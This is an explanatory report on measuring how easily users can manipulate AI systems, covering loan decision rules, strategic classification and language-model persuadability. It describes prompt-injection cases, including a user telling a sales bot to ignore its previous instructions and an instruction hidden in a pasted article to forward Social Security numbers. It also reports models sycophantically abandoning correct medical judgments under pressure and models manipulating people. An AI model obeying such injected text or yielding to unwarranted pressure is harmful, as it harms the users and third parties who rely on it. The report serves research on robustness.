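# Measuring how easily an AI system can be manipulated by its users

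## What does it mean to say that an AI system is manipulable?

An AI system is manipulable to the extent that a user can change its decisions by means that should not affect them. For example, a loan applicant might borrow from a relative for a month to make a savings balance look healthier. A doctor might repeat a wrong diagnosis until the diagnostic software agrees. Someone might hide a forbidden request in a story that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky include resistance to manipulation among their criteria for algorithms that take over social functions. People who buy, build or regulate such systems will want to know how resistant a given system is, which requires a numerical measure.

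Users can manipulate two kinds of system, decision rules and language models. A decision rule is a function that turns facts about a case into a decision, such as a credit score with a cut-off below which the lender refuses the loan. Decision rules also help to settle benefit claims and university admissions. Their inputs are usually fixed fields (income, age of the oldest account, exam grade), so a person can change the decision only by changing what goes into the fields. Gaming means doing this without changing what the rule is meant to detect, such as the likelihood of repayment. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Its users can type anything, so almost any sentence could change the answer, and the same question can get different answers on different runs. The two kinds overlap when, for example, a lender has a language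 model read applications and recommend approval or refusal.

### Where influence becomes manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and from coercion, which leaves the target only one acceptable choice, but they disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. An influential version says it does this by staying hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are a problem for that version because the target can hardly fail to notice them. The second treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator plants a false belief or a misplaced emotion, or, in Claudia Mills's phrase, offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". The third treats it as pressure that falls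 short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug, despite remaining unconvinced, because refusing would upset the doctor.

Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, because trickery alone does not explain nagging and pressure alone does not explain Iago's manipulation of Othello. This definition leaves open why the two count as one phenomenon. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem.

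Barnhill's advice suits measurement well, because a tester needs a list of influences and a reason why each should not count, but not a general definition. The three families still help in drawing up the list. A disguised fact in an application resembles trickery, and a false claim of authority can combine trickery with pressure. A string of odd characters that switches off a safeguard comes closest to bypassing, because it gives no reason at all. These are analogies, and a tester can record that a language model's decision changed without settling whether the model deliberates. Moti Gorin's description of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" probably applies best to machines. A loan decision should depend on the considerations that bear on repayment, and if it depends on the applicant's choice of adjectives instead, something has gone wrong, whatever is happening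 inside the machine.

A system can go wrong even when nobody in charge of it is fooled, as in an old example of Joel Rudinow's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A malingerer who wants a hospital bed pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who believes him and asks the psychiatric ward to admit him. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but the hospital's rules require admission at an officer's request. The malingerer has deceived the officer and gamed the rule, which worked exactly as written. Other decision rules can be gamed in the same way. Language models can look more like the officer, who was deceived, although it is hard to distinguish between influencing a target's psychology and changing its situation, even when the target is a person.

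### When the system is the target

Most research on "AI manipulation" concerns systems that manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, reports experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India talked to a model about public policy, finance and health. It measures how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether those tactics changed what people believed and did. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios to see when the models would mislead others.

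*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) names four factors that characterize manipulation by AI systems: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It also mentions "strategic manipulation", in which people adapt their behavior to a deployed system to get a better outcome, but sets this aside as a different use of the word. This report is about manipulation in that second sense, to which some of the four factors apply better than others.

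The concept of an incentive carries over easily from manipulation by an AI system to manipulation of one. For Carroll and colleagues, an incentive exists when changing a person's behavior or beliefs would raise the reward that the AI system receives in training. Finding out whether it exists can require a model of the whole training set-up. When the system is the target, the user has the incentive, which is often plain from the decision at stake, such as a loan, a grade or a refund. This incentive belongs in the threat model, which states who the manipulator is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have.

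Intent matters less, and a test of manipulability can mostly do without it. The four authors want it in order to separate a system's accidental behavior from its systematic behavior, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure it. A language model prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, will give in both to a schemer and to someone who is honestly mistaken. The weakness is the same in both cases, though the user's intent affects how much to blame the user.

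Covertness is the condition that carries over least well from people to AI systems. Carroll and colleagues define it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them, and think it likely to be a prerequisite of manipulation. A scoring formula isn't aware of anything, so every attempt to influence it would count as covert, and the condition couldn't distinguish manipulation from other influence. With language models, some of the crudest attempts are open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a user tells a car dealer's sales bot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1. The part of covertness that still applies is disguise, where an input misrepresents its source or what it is evidence of.

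Manipulating an AI system can also cause harm, but to other people rather than to the system. The lender loses money, or an honest applicant loses a place to someone who coached their answers. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition that counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires estimating what would have happened without the action. The person's starting state is a poor estimate, because people change even when nobody manipulates them. Testers face the same problem when they measure how much a manipulation affected an AI system, though it is easier to handle there.

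### Who may tell the system what to do

Whether an influence is legitimate often depends on whose it is. Four parties matter. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to work in a business or public office, and the user talks to it or, with a decision rule, is the person whose case it decides. Third parties have no standing in the exchange but may get text or data into it. (Company documents use other words: what OpenAI calls a "developer" is a customer who builds applications on its models, roughly the deployer, and Anthropic, in the document that describes the intended character of its Claude models, writes "operator".)

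Both companies rank these parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. It gives quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority unless someone who has authority delegates it to them. Anthropic distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from others whose interests count but who have no authority to instruct it.

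The same words can therefore be an instruction or an attack, depending on where they come from. A user may ask an assistant to search a mailbox for Social Security numbers and forward the results. In one of OpenAI's examples, that request appears at the end of a productivity article the user has pasted in for a summary. OpenAI wants the model to summarize the article, point out the strange line and ask whether the user meant it. The user is the likely victim here, so a test of how well a model resists its users would miss the problem. The risk is greater with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) note in *Persuasion Propagation* that such agents take in text from email, calendars, web pages and workplace chat as they work, much of it from people other than the user.

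### Steerability and persuadability

Steerability, the degree to which a system follows instructions from people entitled to give them, is a selling point. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that users and deployers may openly change a model's tone, level of detail and even point of view, within safety limits. Only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, so that a change of factual stance stays visible. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes authorized steerability, where well-meaning operators enforce the behavior they intend, from unauthorized steerability, where attackers draw out behavior the system should not show. Unauthorized steerability is a form of manipulability. According to the paper, when anyone can download a model's parameters, the mechanisms that give builders control also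 help attackers, so reducing one kind of steerability may also reduce the other.

A measure that ignores whether users are entitled to steer the model will confuse manipulation with legitimate instruction-following. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, define "LLM manipulability" as the extent to which changes in wording and context can systematically steer a model's responses. They gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, repeating each prompt ten times. Every prompt stated a belief, such as that gravity makes objects fall toward Earth, and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on evidence for the user's view, or on evidence against it. A model that ignores this instruction gives the same answer in both cases, so its answer matches one instruction and not the other, and it scores 0.5. The six models scored between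 0.59 and 0.84. When the prompt only revealed the user's belief, their rates of agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.57, close to chance.

The higher scores are hard to interpret as manipulation. A user is entitled to ask for the case against an opinion about the French Revolution, and a model should supply it. The charge of manipulation is stronger for the gravity question, because the user also asks whether the claim is true, and "no" is false however the request is framed. The score combines both kinds of answer. The lower rates, from prompts without any instruction, are closer to what most people would call undue influence.

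Persuadability is how much a system's decisions change in response to arguments, good or bad. Neither very high nor very low persuadability is desirable. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes models that changed their medical judgment under repeated pressure and according to the seniority of the clinician who disagreed, and that did not reliably distinguish valid views from fabricated ones. It concludes that making AI harder to persuade is no solution, because persuasion can also correct an error. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models in the role of judge, also does not specify a correct amount. Manipulability is only the part of persuadability that the merits of the argument do not justify. That part is a weakness even when the outcome is good, as when a model switches from a wrong diagnosis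 to the right one because a user falsely claims to be a professor.

### Comparing a case with itself

The basic measurement is a matched comparison. A tester gives the system a case, then gives it the same case with only the manipulation added, and checks whether the decision changes. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the tester runs both versions repeatedly and compares rates. If *p*(*x*) is the share of runs in which case *x* gets the decision the manipulator wants, and *p*(*x*, *m*) is the share with manipulation *m* added, then the effect of *m* on *x* is *p*(*x*, *m*) − *p*(*x*).

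"Nothing else altered" is a demanding condition because someone has to know, or assume, that the merits of the case have not changed. If the added sentence gives a relevant new fact about the applicant's income, the case has changed and perhaps the decision should too. Similarly, an applicant who pays off a credit card raises their credit score and may also have become a better risk.

Even then, there is no single answer. A lender might use a language model to read loan files and recommend whether to approve them. Suppose a tester has ten files that should be refused under the lender's policy, eight clearly and two by a narrow margin. One applicant adds a false claim that the branch manager has already agreed to the loan. Another used to work for the lender and knows which phrases the model responds to. As a control, the tester also adds a harmless sentence about the weather. The invented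 figures below show the share of runs in which the model recommends approval.

| Files | Plain file | Harmless sentence | False claim about the manager | Ex-employee's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clear refusals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Two narrow refusals | 10% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| All ten | 2% | 4% | 14% | 22% |

The false claim raises the system's approvals by an average of 12 percentage points compared with the plain file, and by 10 compared with the file containing the harmless sentence, because any extra text affects its decisions slightly. The effect is 50 points on the narrow refusals and zero on the clear ones, so a tester can get almost any result in that range by choosing the files. The ex-employee's wording raises the same system's approvals by 18 points on average and by 70 on the narrow refusals.

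The baseline can matter more in practice than in the invented table. Jeong and colleagues asked models for their position on controversial claims, exposed them to text for the other side, and checked whether a new position survived eight unrelated exchanges. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, switched and kept the new position in 87% of trials with no persuasion tactic, and in only 66% to 81% when the text used one. Compared with that baseline, the tactics made it switch less, even though its raw rates make it look like the most persuadable of the three models tested. GPT-4.1 nano's rate rose from 52% without a tactic to between 63% and 69% with one, which looks more like an effect of the tactics.

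Dependence on the case also appears outside loan files. In related research on models that mislead others, Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by manipulation rate in each of six settings. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. How easily models give in to users is a separate property and may be more consistent across settings, but a ranking from one kind of task still needs to be checked on another before anyone relies on it.

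The remaining choice is between the average and the worst case. The average suits a lender who wants to know what ordinary applicants would gain if many of them tried the same trick. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that were judged to succeed, is usually an average of this kind. The average is a poor guide to what a determined person can achieve. On a clear refusal, the ex-employee's wording works in only one run out of twenty, but if that person can submit the file twenty times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval is about 64%. A worst-case figure is meant to capture this, but it records only the worst result the testers managed to find, and a tester with more time or better information may find something worse.

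## Why should a system that decides about people be transparent and hard to manipulate?

Banks expect a loan officer to refuse bribes, and applicants expect the officer to treat similar cases the same way and to explain a rejection. In their 2011 draft chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that software that takes over the job should meet the same expectations.

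Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that building a robot arm that must not crush bystanders poses new programming problems, but is morally similar to making a sofa that must not catch fire. An algorithm that takes on "cognitive work with social dimensions", however, "inherits the social requirements" that people already place on whoever does that work. Their chapter lists six of these requirements as a small sample. The algorithm should be transparent, predictable, incorruptible and open to audit, someone should be responsible for what it does, and it should not make innocent people "scream with helpless frustration".

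Some requirements for human decision-makers respond to human weaknesses, so they don't automatically apply to the systems that replace them. Banks, for example, forbid bribes because a loan should depend on the merits of the case. Nobody can bribe a scoring formula, but an applicant who gets a loan approved by putting a certain phrase in the file defeats the purpose of that rule just as a bribe would.

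A program cannot lose its job or pay damages, so a person has to answer for its decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that officials already hide behind procedures that spread responsibility until nobody is to blame, and they expect AI systems to make this even easier. Letting officials override the system may not help, because an official who overrides it takes the blame if the case goes wrong, while one who accepts its decision can blame the system. A clerk who suspects that an applicant has rigged a file therefore has a career reason to let the approval stand.

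### A mortgage refusal, a precedent and a luggage scanner

The chapter's main example is a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm is not given an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

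This fault has the same form as manipulability, because something that should not count is changing the decision, even though nobody is manipulating the system. The test with ten applications resembles the matched comparison and relies on the same assumption that the merits are equal, for which the bank has only the panel's word. The test detects the problem without anyone examining how the system works internally, but someone has to do that to find the cause and repair it.

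Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want algorithms to be "predictable to those they govern". They compare this with *stare decisis*, the legal principle that binds judges to follow earlier decisions whenever possible. They defend tying the future to the past, even as technology improves, because people can write contracts only if they know how courts will enforce them. In their view, the law exists more to give citizens a stable setting in which to run their own lives than to optimize society. Similarly, a mortgage applicant who knows that the bank wants two years in the same job can put off changing jobs.

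A system can be transparent without being predictable, or the reverse. A lender that publishes its rule and rewrites it every week is transparent, but nobody can plan around the rule. A neural network that nobody can interpret may still be quite predictable to a broker who has sent it a thousand applications, as long as the lender never retrains it. That broker can also tell clients which details to misrepresent. The lender could make this harder by changing the model often, but then honest applicants could no longer plan.

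The chapter illustrates the need to resist manipulation with a vision system that scans airport luggage for bombs. The system has to withstand people who deliberately search for its flaws, such as a shape that stops it from recognizing a pistol packed alongside. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that robustness against manipulation is an ordinary criterion in information security, "nearly the criterion", but seldom appears in machine learning journals, which they found focused more on how algorithms scale up on larger parallel computers.

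That was a fair description in 2011, but it no longer is. A few researchers had already taken up the problem by then. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, modeled the contest between spammers and spam filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image, and such "adversarial examples" soon became a large field of research. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues came close to building the luggage example when they printed a sticker that, placed beside a banana, made an image classifier report a toaster. More recent studies examine how easily users sway or steer language models. Robustness is now a standard topic in machine learning, but researchers still have no generally accepted scale for comparing the robustness of different systems.

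### What an auditor gains from a decision tree

If the bank's algorithm is a complicated neural network (a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts) or the product of a genetic algorithm (which breeds programs by random variation and selection), it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it judges applicants by race. Programmers can much more easily inspect a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, or a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to map how factors depend on one another. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say little about which kind of model the bank should use.

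The passage favors decision trees and Bayesian networks because they are easier to inspect, and uses the comparison with precedent to support predictability in any model. It does not argue, as some summaries claim, that trees should replace neural networks because trees satisfy norms of transparency and predictability.

An invented lender's decision tree might have three lines:

1. If the applicant's savings on the day of application are below $5,000, refuse.
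2. Otherwise, if any past address is in a listed district, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

An auditor can check this tree in an afternoon. In line 2, the algorithm uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas, which is the kind of fault Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an auditor finding. The auditor can look up the listed districts in census figures, see that their residents are mostly poor and mostly black, and explain the lawsuit even though no line mentions race.

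The auditor can also rule out possible reasons for a rejection. Bostrom and Yudkowsky joke that an applicant might be failing because of a first name that is common among people who don't repay, but no line of this tree refers to names. No line refers to letters or the branch manager either, so a flattering letter or a false claim about the manager can't affect the result. Testing can't give the same guarantee for a language model that reads the whole file, because a tester can try only some of the sentences an applicant might write.

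The guarantee holds only for small decision trees. A tree that a program learns from a large data set can have thousands of branches, and statisticians often average hundreds of trees in a random forest, which nobody can read line by line.

### Whether norms must be free to change

Christopher Santos-Lang, a designer of computer systems who writes about machine ethics, is often credited with replying to Bostrom and Yudkowsky that the norms of any age must be free to change, so neural networks and genetic algorithms are preferable to decision trees. His writings support only part of this account. The paper usually cited dates from 2002, as he confirms in a note, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), so it cannot have answered a chapter that Bostrom and Yudkowsky drafted nine years later. He adds in the note that readers had persuaded him that people have no more reason to despair of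 how learning machines will behave than of how their own children will.

He certainly holds the premise about norms. In his chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015), he argues that reformers can improve on inherited norms, either because nobody has yet found perfect ones or because good ones have decayed. He considers this a weakness of machines that take their norms on faith. In *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014), he writes that "inherited norms are likely imperfect". But he concludes that designers should model their systems on successful teams, which would still include machines that follow fixed rules, alongside others that learn from success, generate random novelty or favor their closest connections.

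Rules can stay readable as norms change. Courts sometimes overrule precedents, and the invented lender can delete line 2. One of Santos-Lang's examples, a financial trading program, keeps an explicit set of trading rules, alters them at random, tests the old and new versions in simulated trading and discards whichever would have earned less. As long as the set stays small, a person could read the current version at any time.

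Santos-Lang's argument about manipulation is more of a challenge to a bank that wants a single, well-inspected tree. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter tried to trick people into giving a stranger what they believed was a lethal electric shock. Santos-Lang reports that 34% to 39% of people resisted over many repetitions, and suggests that this minority may help to protect society from "malicious social engineering". Mass-produced machines would lack such a minority, so if every lender bought the same model, a trick that worked on one copy would work on all of them.

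Using several different models can make manipulation easier or harder, depending on how their decisions are combined. Suppose a trick has a 20% chance of fooling each of five different models, independently of the others. If the models belong to five lenders and the applicant needs only one loan, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If one lender runs all five and requires at least three approvals, the chance is about 6%. With five copies of a single model, the trick would fool either all of them or none, so the chance would be 20% in both cases. A mix of models is also harder to inspect than a single decision tree.

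### Interpretable models and the right to an explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can understand, which she calls interpretable, over black boxes. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for people to understand or secret because a company owns it. Many researchers try to make black boxes acceptable by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first and so "explains" it. Rudin wants courts, hospitals and other users to choose an interpretable model from the start.

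She argues in part that the second model cannot be fully faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody can be sure which. An explanation can mislead even when it agrees closely with the original. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An imitation could match their predictions by using race. A defendant would then read "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black", although the original model never used race.

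Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. On data organized into meaningful fields, such as age or income, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained far more by using interpretable models to find errors in the data and then reprocessing it.

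Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, yet according to Rudin, a list of three rules based only on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. She also calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. Each entry is also a place where someone could give a false answer. The short rule list leaves a defendant little to misstate, because officials can check both age and past crimes against records.

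The main objection to Rudin is about scope, since her claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data. She grants that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, brings major gains in areas such as computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models too. No known three-line rule can read an applicant's letter as well as a language model does. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, nevertheless questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. A lender, at least, could stop reading letters and use a form with twelve fields, which would capture less about an applicant but leave far fewer ways to manipulate the decision. A company that charges for each prediction has a commercial reason to prefer a black box, because it could lose its business to a rule short enough to fit on a card.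 Rudin thinks only policy can overcome that obstacle.

Rudin is mainly concerned with the quality of decisions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starts from the interests of the people being decided about. One of these is what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to those who decide about them and to pursue those interests within an institution. Before a decision, people need to know the rules so they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution reached its decision so they can contest a mistake or hold someone to account. A refused applicant who learns that line 2 was responsible can point out that the bank has the wrong address on file. Vredenburgh argues that informed self-advocacy is important enough to justify a right to explanation.

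Opponents can object that the drawbacks of a right to an explanation, including manipulation, outweigh its benefits. An explanation precise enough to help people plan may also help them cheat. An institution that must explain every decision may also fall back on cruder rules and make more mistakes, which harms the people the right is meant to protect. The strength of this objection depends partly on how many people would exploit an explanation, which is an empirical question. The right also has little value unless the explanation is true, and a language model's explanation of its own decision may be false.

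### From transparent to hard to manipulate

These arguments give good reasons for transparency, but a transparent system can still be easy to manipulate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat transparency and resistance to manipulation as separate requirements, and their examples suggest why. They want an auditor to be able to inspect the mortgage algorithm, but an airport that told passengers about its scanner's blind spots would make an attack easier.

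Line 1 of the invented tree can be manipulated too, because it checks savings on a single day. An auditor or an applicant who reads it will notice that someone with $3,200 can borrow $1,800 from a relative that morning and return it in the evening. The auditor can recommend that the lender use the average balance over six months. The applicant would then have to hold the extra $1,800 for all six months, or $10,800 for one of them, which most people could not borrow from a relative. If the lender had kept the tree secret, fewer applicants would have known the trick, but an experienced broker might have worked it out, and no outsider could have recommended the fix. Whether openness helps depends on how quickly the lender acts on what its auditor finds.

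Openness favors manipulators more when the system is a large neural network than when it is a short decision tree. An auditor who receives the network's weights gets billions of numbers but no readable rule. An attacker doesn't need to understand the weights, because a standard calculation shows which small change to the input would shift the output most, and the attacker can repeat it until the decision changes. The auditor can run the same search and may find weaknesses first, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. With a three-line decision tree, an auditor can prove that a particular field has no influence just by reading it.

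Some lenders might therefore show the system to auditors and hide it from applicants. This keeps most of the benefit that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe in the mortgage case, but it takes away applicants' ability to plan, which they and Vredenburgh want to protect. It also works only while the rule stays secret, and employees who know it will eventually change jobs and could reveal it.

### Turning the criteria into observations

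To compare systems on these criteria, an assessor needs something to observe for each. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't define incorruptibility, but its nearest equivalent for software is the robustness against manipulation that they require of the luggage scanner. Transparency needs two rows in the table because seeing a rule and learning the true reason for one decision require different tests. Criteria are easiest to measure when an assessor can count correct predictions or repeated decisions. Robustness is harder to measure because the result also depends on which manipulations the assessor thinks of trying.

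| Criterion | What an assessor can observe | Is there a measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Whether a complainant can find a named person with the power to change the decision, and how long it takes | Only simple counts, such as days until someone answers |
| Rule transparency | Whether people who have the rule can work out its decision on new cases | Yes: the share of cases they get right, or the number of conditions they must follow |
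| Reason transparency | Whether the decision changes when the stated reason no longer applies | Partly: agreement between explanation and system is easy to measure, but Rudin's false explanation by race would score well |
| Auditability | Whether an outsider with the records can reproduce past decisions and find a fault that a tester has planted | Possible: the share of decisions reproduced or faults found, but no standard test |
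| Incorruptibility | How much the decision changes when a tester adds a manipulation and leaves the merits alone | Several, including the attack success rate, but none that is generally accepted |
| Predictability | Whether applicants can foresee the decision, and whether the same file gets the same result next week | Yes: the accuracy of their forecasts and the rate of agreement between repeated runs |
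| Avoiding helpless frustration | Whether people whom the system wrongly refuses can find out why and get the decision reversed | Partly: the share of appeals that succeed, which misses everyone who gives up |

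## How is the gaming of a decision rule measured?

Gaming a decision rule is easier to measure than manipulating a language model, because the rule's inputs are a fixed set of fields. If a lender knows what approval is worth to applicants and what each change to their data would cost them, it can calculate before anyone applies who will game its rule. Most measures in strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects change their data in response, come from this calculation.

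*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model with the example of a school that selects its pupils. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books would help to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who learn about the rule can buy books that nobody reads, which makes the number of books a poor guide to how the child will do.

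### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which the decider publishes a rule and each person then chooses whether to change their data. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the rule approves someone with data *x* and 0 if it refuses them. Approval is worth *v*, and changing the data from *x* to *x*′ costs *c*(*x*, *x*′). A person whose true data are *x* reports

Δ(*x*) = the *x*′ that maximizes *v* · *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

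Someone whom the rule already approves changes nothing. Anyone else looks for the cheapest change that would bring approval, and makes it if it costs less than *v*. (Hardt and colleagues score approval as 1 and refusal as −1, so approval is always worth 2 in their version.)

The decider wants each decision to match *h*(*x*), the correct decision on the person's original data. The rule's accuracy after gaming is the share of people for whom it does:

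*U*(*f*) = P[*f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*)].

A naive decider picks the rule that would be most accurate if nobody changed their data. A decider who anticipates gaming works out how people would respond to each possible rule and picks the rule with the highest *U*.

Suppose 100 loan applicants are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 10, and the lender sets the cut-off at 6 because it wants to approve the 40 who score 6 or more. Approval is worth 5 to each applicant and each added point costs 2, so applicants will add as many as 2.5 points to get approved. Everyone between 3.5 and 6 raises their score to 6. This turns 25 rejections into approvals, so the lender approves 65 people instead of 40.

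A lender that anticipates this sets the cut-off at 8.5. Applicants who score 6 or more can afford to reach it and the rest can't, so the lender approves exactly the 40 people it wanted. But the 25 of them who score between 6 and 8.5 now have to buy points, spending an average of 2.5 per person, or 62.5 in total. At the lower cut-off, 25 unqualified applicants spent the same total to get approved, so raising the cut-off shifts the whole cost from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

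### What to count

The table shows what happens at these two cut-offs and three others.

| Cut-off | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that flip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Correct decisions if nobody changes their data | 100% | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Correct decisions after everyone responds | 75% | 85% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Cost of approval for someone just below 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
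| Average burden on a qualified applicant | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.56 | 2.25 |

The share of decisions flipped, P[*f*(Δ(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)], is the simplest measure and the closest to the matched comparison. It can't help choose a cut-off here, because it is 25% at every cut-off, even though every flip is a mistake at a cut-off of 6 and every flip corrects a mistake at 8.5.

Lost accuracy is the fall in the share of correct decisions once people respond to the rule. It is 25 percentage points at a cut-off of 6. At 8.5 it is minus 25, because this cut-off is accurate only if people game it. If applicants are more honest or less well informed than the lender assumed, the lender will refuse 25 of the 40 people it wanted to accept.

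One measure is the lowest cost of getting a particular applicant approved, which is the smallest *c*(*x*, *x*′) for which *f*(*x*′) = 1. For an unqualified applicant who scores just below 6, this cost is almost zero at the lowest cut-off and 5, the full value of the loan, at a cut-off of 8.5. Security engineers give similar figures for the cost of breaking a lock. The measure doesn't depend on how many applicants try to cheat, but a lender has to decide whether to report it for the cheat with the lowest cost or for an average one.

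For a qualified applicant, the same price is a burden. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average of this price over everyone who deserves approval:

*B*(*f*) = E[cheapest successful change | the person is qualified].

In the loan example, a cut-off of 8.5 gives a ratio of 62.5 ÷ 40, or about 1.56. A lender wants approval to be hard for unqualified people to get and easy for qualified ones, but raising a single cut-off makes it harder for both.

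Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. They assume that moving to a position with a higher chance of repayment always costs something, and that moving further costs more. Under that assumption, any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the naive rule also places a higher burden on qualified people. They criticize earlier research for considering only the lender's side, an approach that leads to the cut-off of 8.5. In the table, raising the cut-off from 6 to 7 prevents ten wrong approvals and costs qualified applicants 10 in total. Raising it from 8 to 8.5 prevents only five and costs them another 22.5. A lender that gives the burden any weight might well choose a cut-off between 6 and 8.5. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organization after a disaster. The people who most need help may find it very hard to change their data, but false claims use up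 money that the organization needs for them.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If some applicants pay 3 for each point instead of 2, perhaps because they have no relative to borrow from, the average burden on the qualified ones at a cut-off of 8.5 is 2.34 instead of 1.56. These applicants are also willing to buy only 1.67 points, so the lender refuses qualified applicants among them who score between 6 and 6.83. Milli and colleagues prove that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, raising the cut-off never narrows the gap in burden and usually widens it. The gap can also widen when costs are equal, if the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. In a set of 301,536 American credit scores, they found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. The data don't include the cost of raising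 a score, but the gap grew with the cut-off across the range of costs that Milli and colleagues assumed.

### When there is more than one way to cheat

The loan example uses a single scale, so the lender only has to move a cut-off, but real applications have many fields. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem stays manageable if costs are "separable", which roughly means that each set of data can be given a number, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. The best rule is then still a cut-off on that number, and a lender can find a nearly optimal one from a moderate number of past cases. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large population.

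"Strategic Classification" tested its method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. The paper chose 15 features of each review and rated how hard or damaging it would be for a spammer to change each one, on a three-level scale. For example, a spammer can easily write a longer message but loses business by deleting the link it is meant to spread. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers changed their reviews only a little and the ratings were partly wrong. But the paper simulated these changes, so the test can't show whether real spammers would respond as the model assumes.

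Sometimes it is easier to list the possible changes to an application than to estimate how difficult each one is. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, draw a graph in which each point is a possible application and a line joins two applications if a person with one could submit the other. They call the largest number of lines at any point Δ (here a number, not the function above). In their setting, applicants arrive one at a time and the lender can revise its rule after each mistake. They prove that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes, even when a perfect rule exists. If an application has twelve yes-or-no fields and a person can falsify any one of them, Δ is 12. Δ is therefore a crude measure of how exposed a set of fields is to gaming, whatever rule the lender applies.

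### Gaming and real improvement

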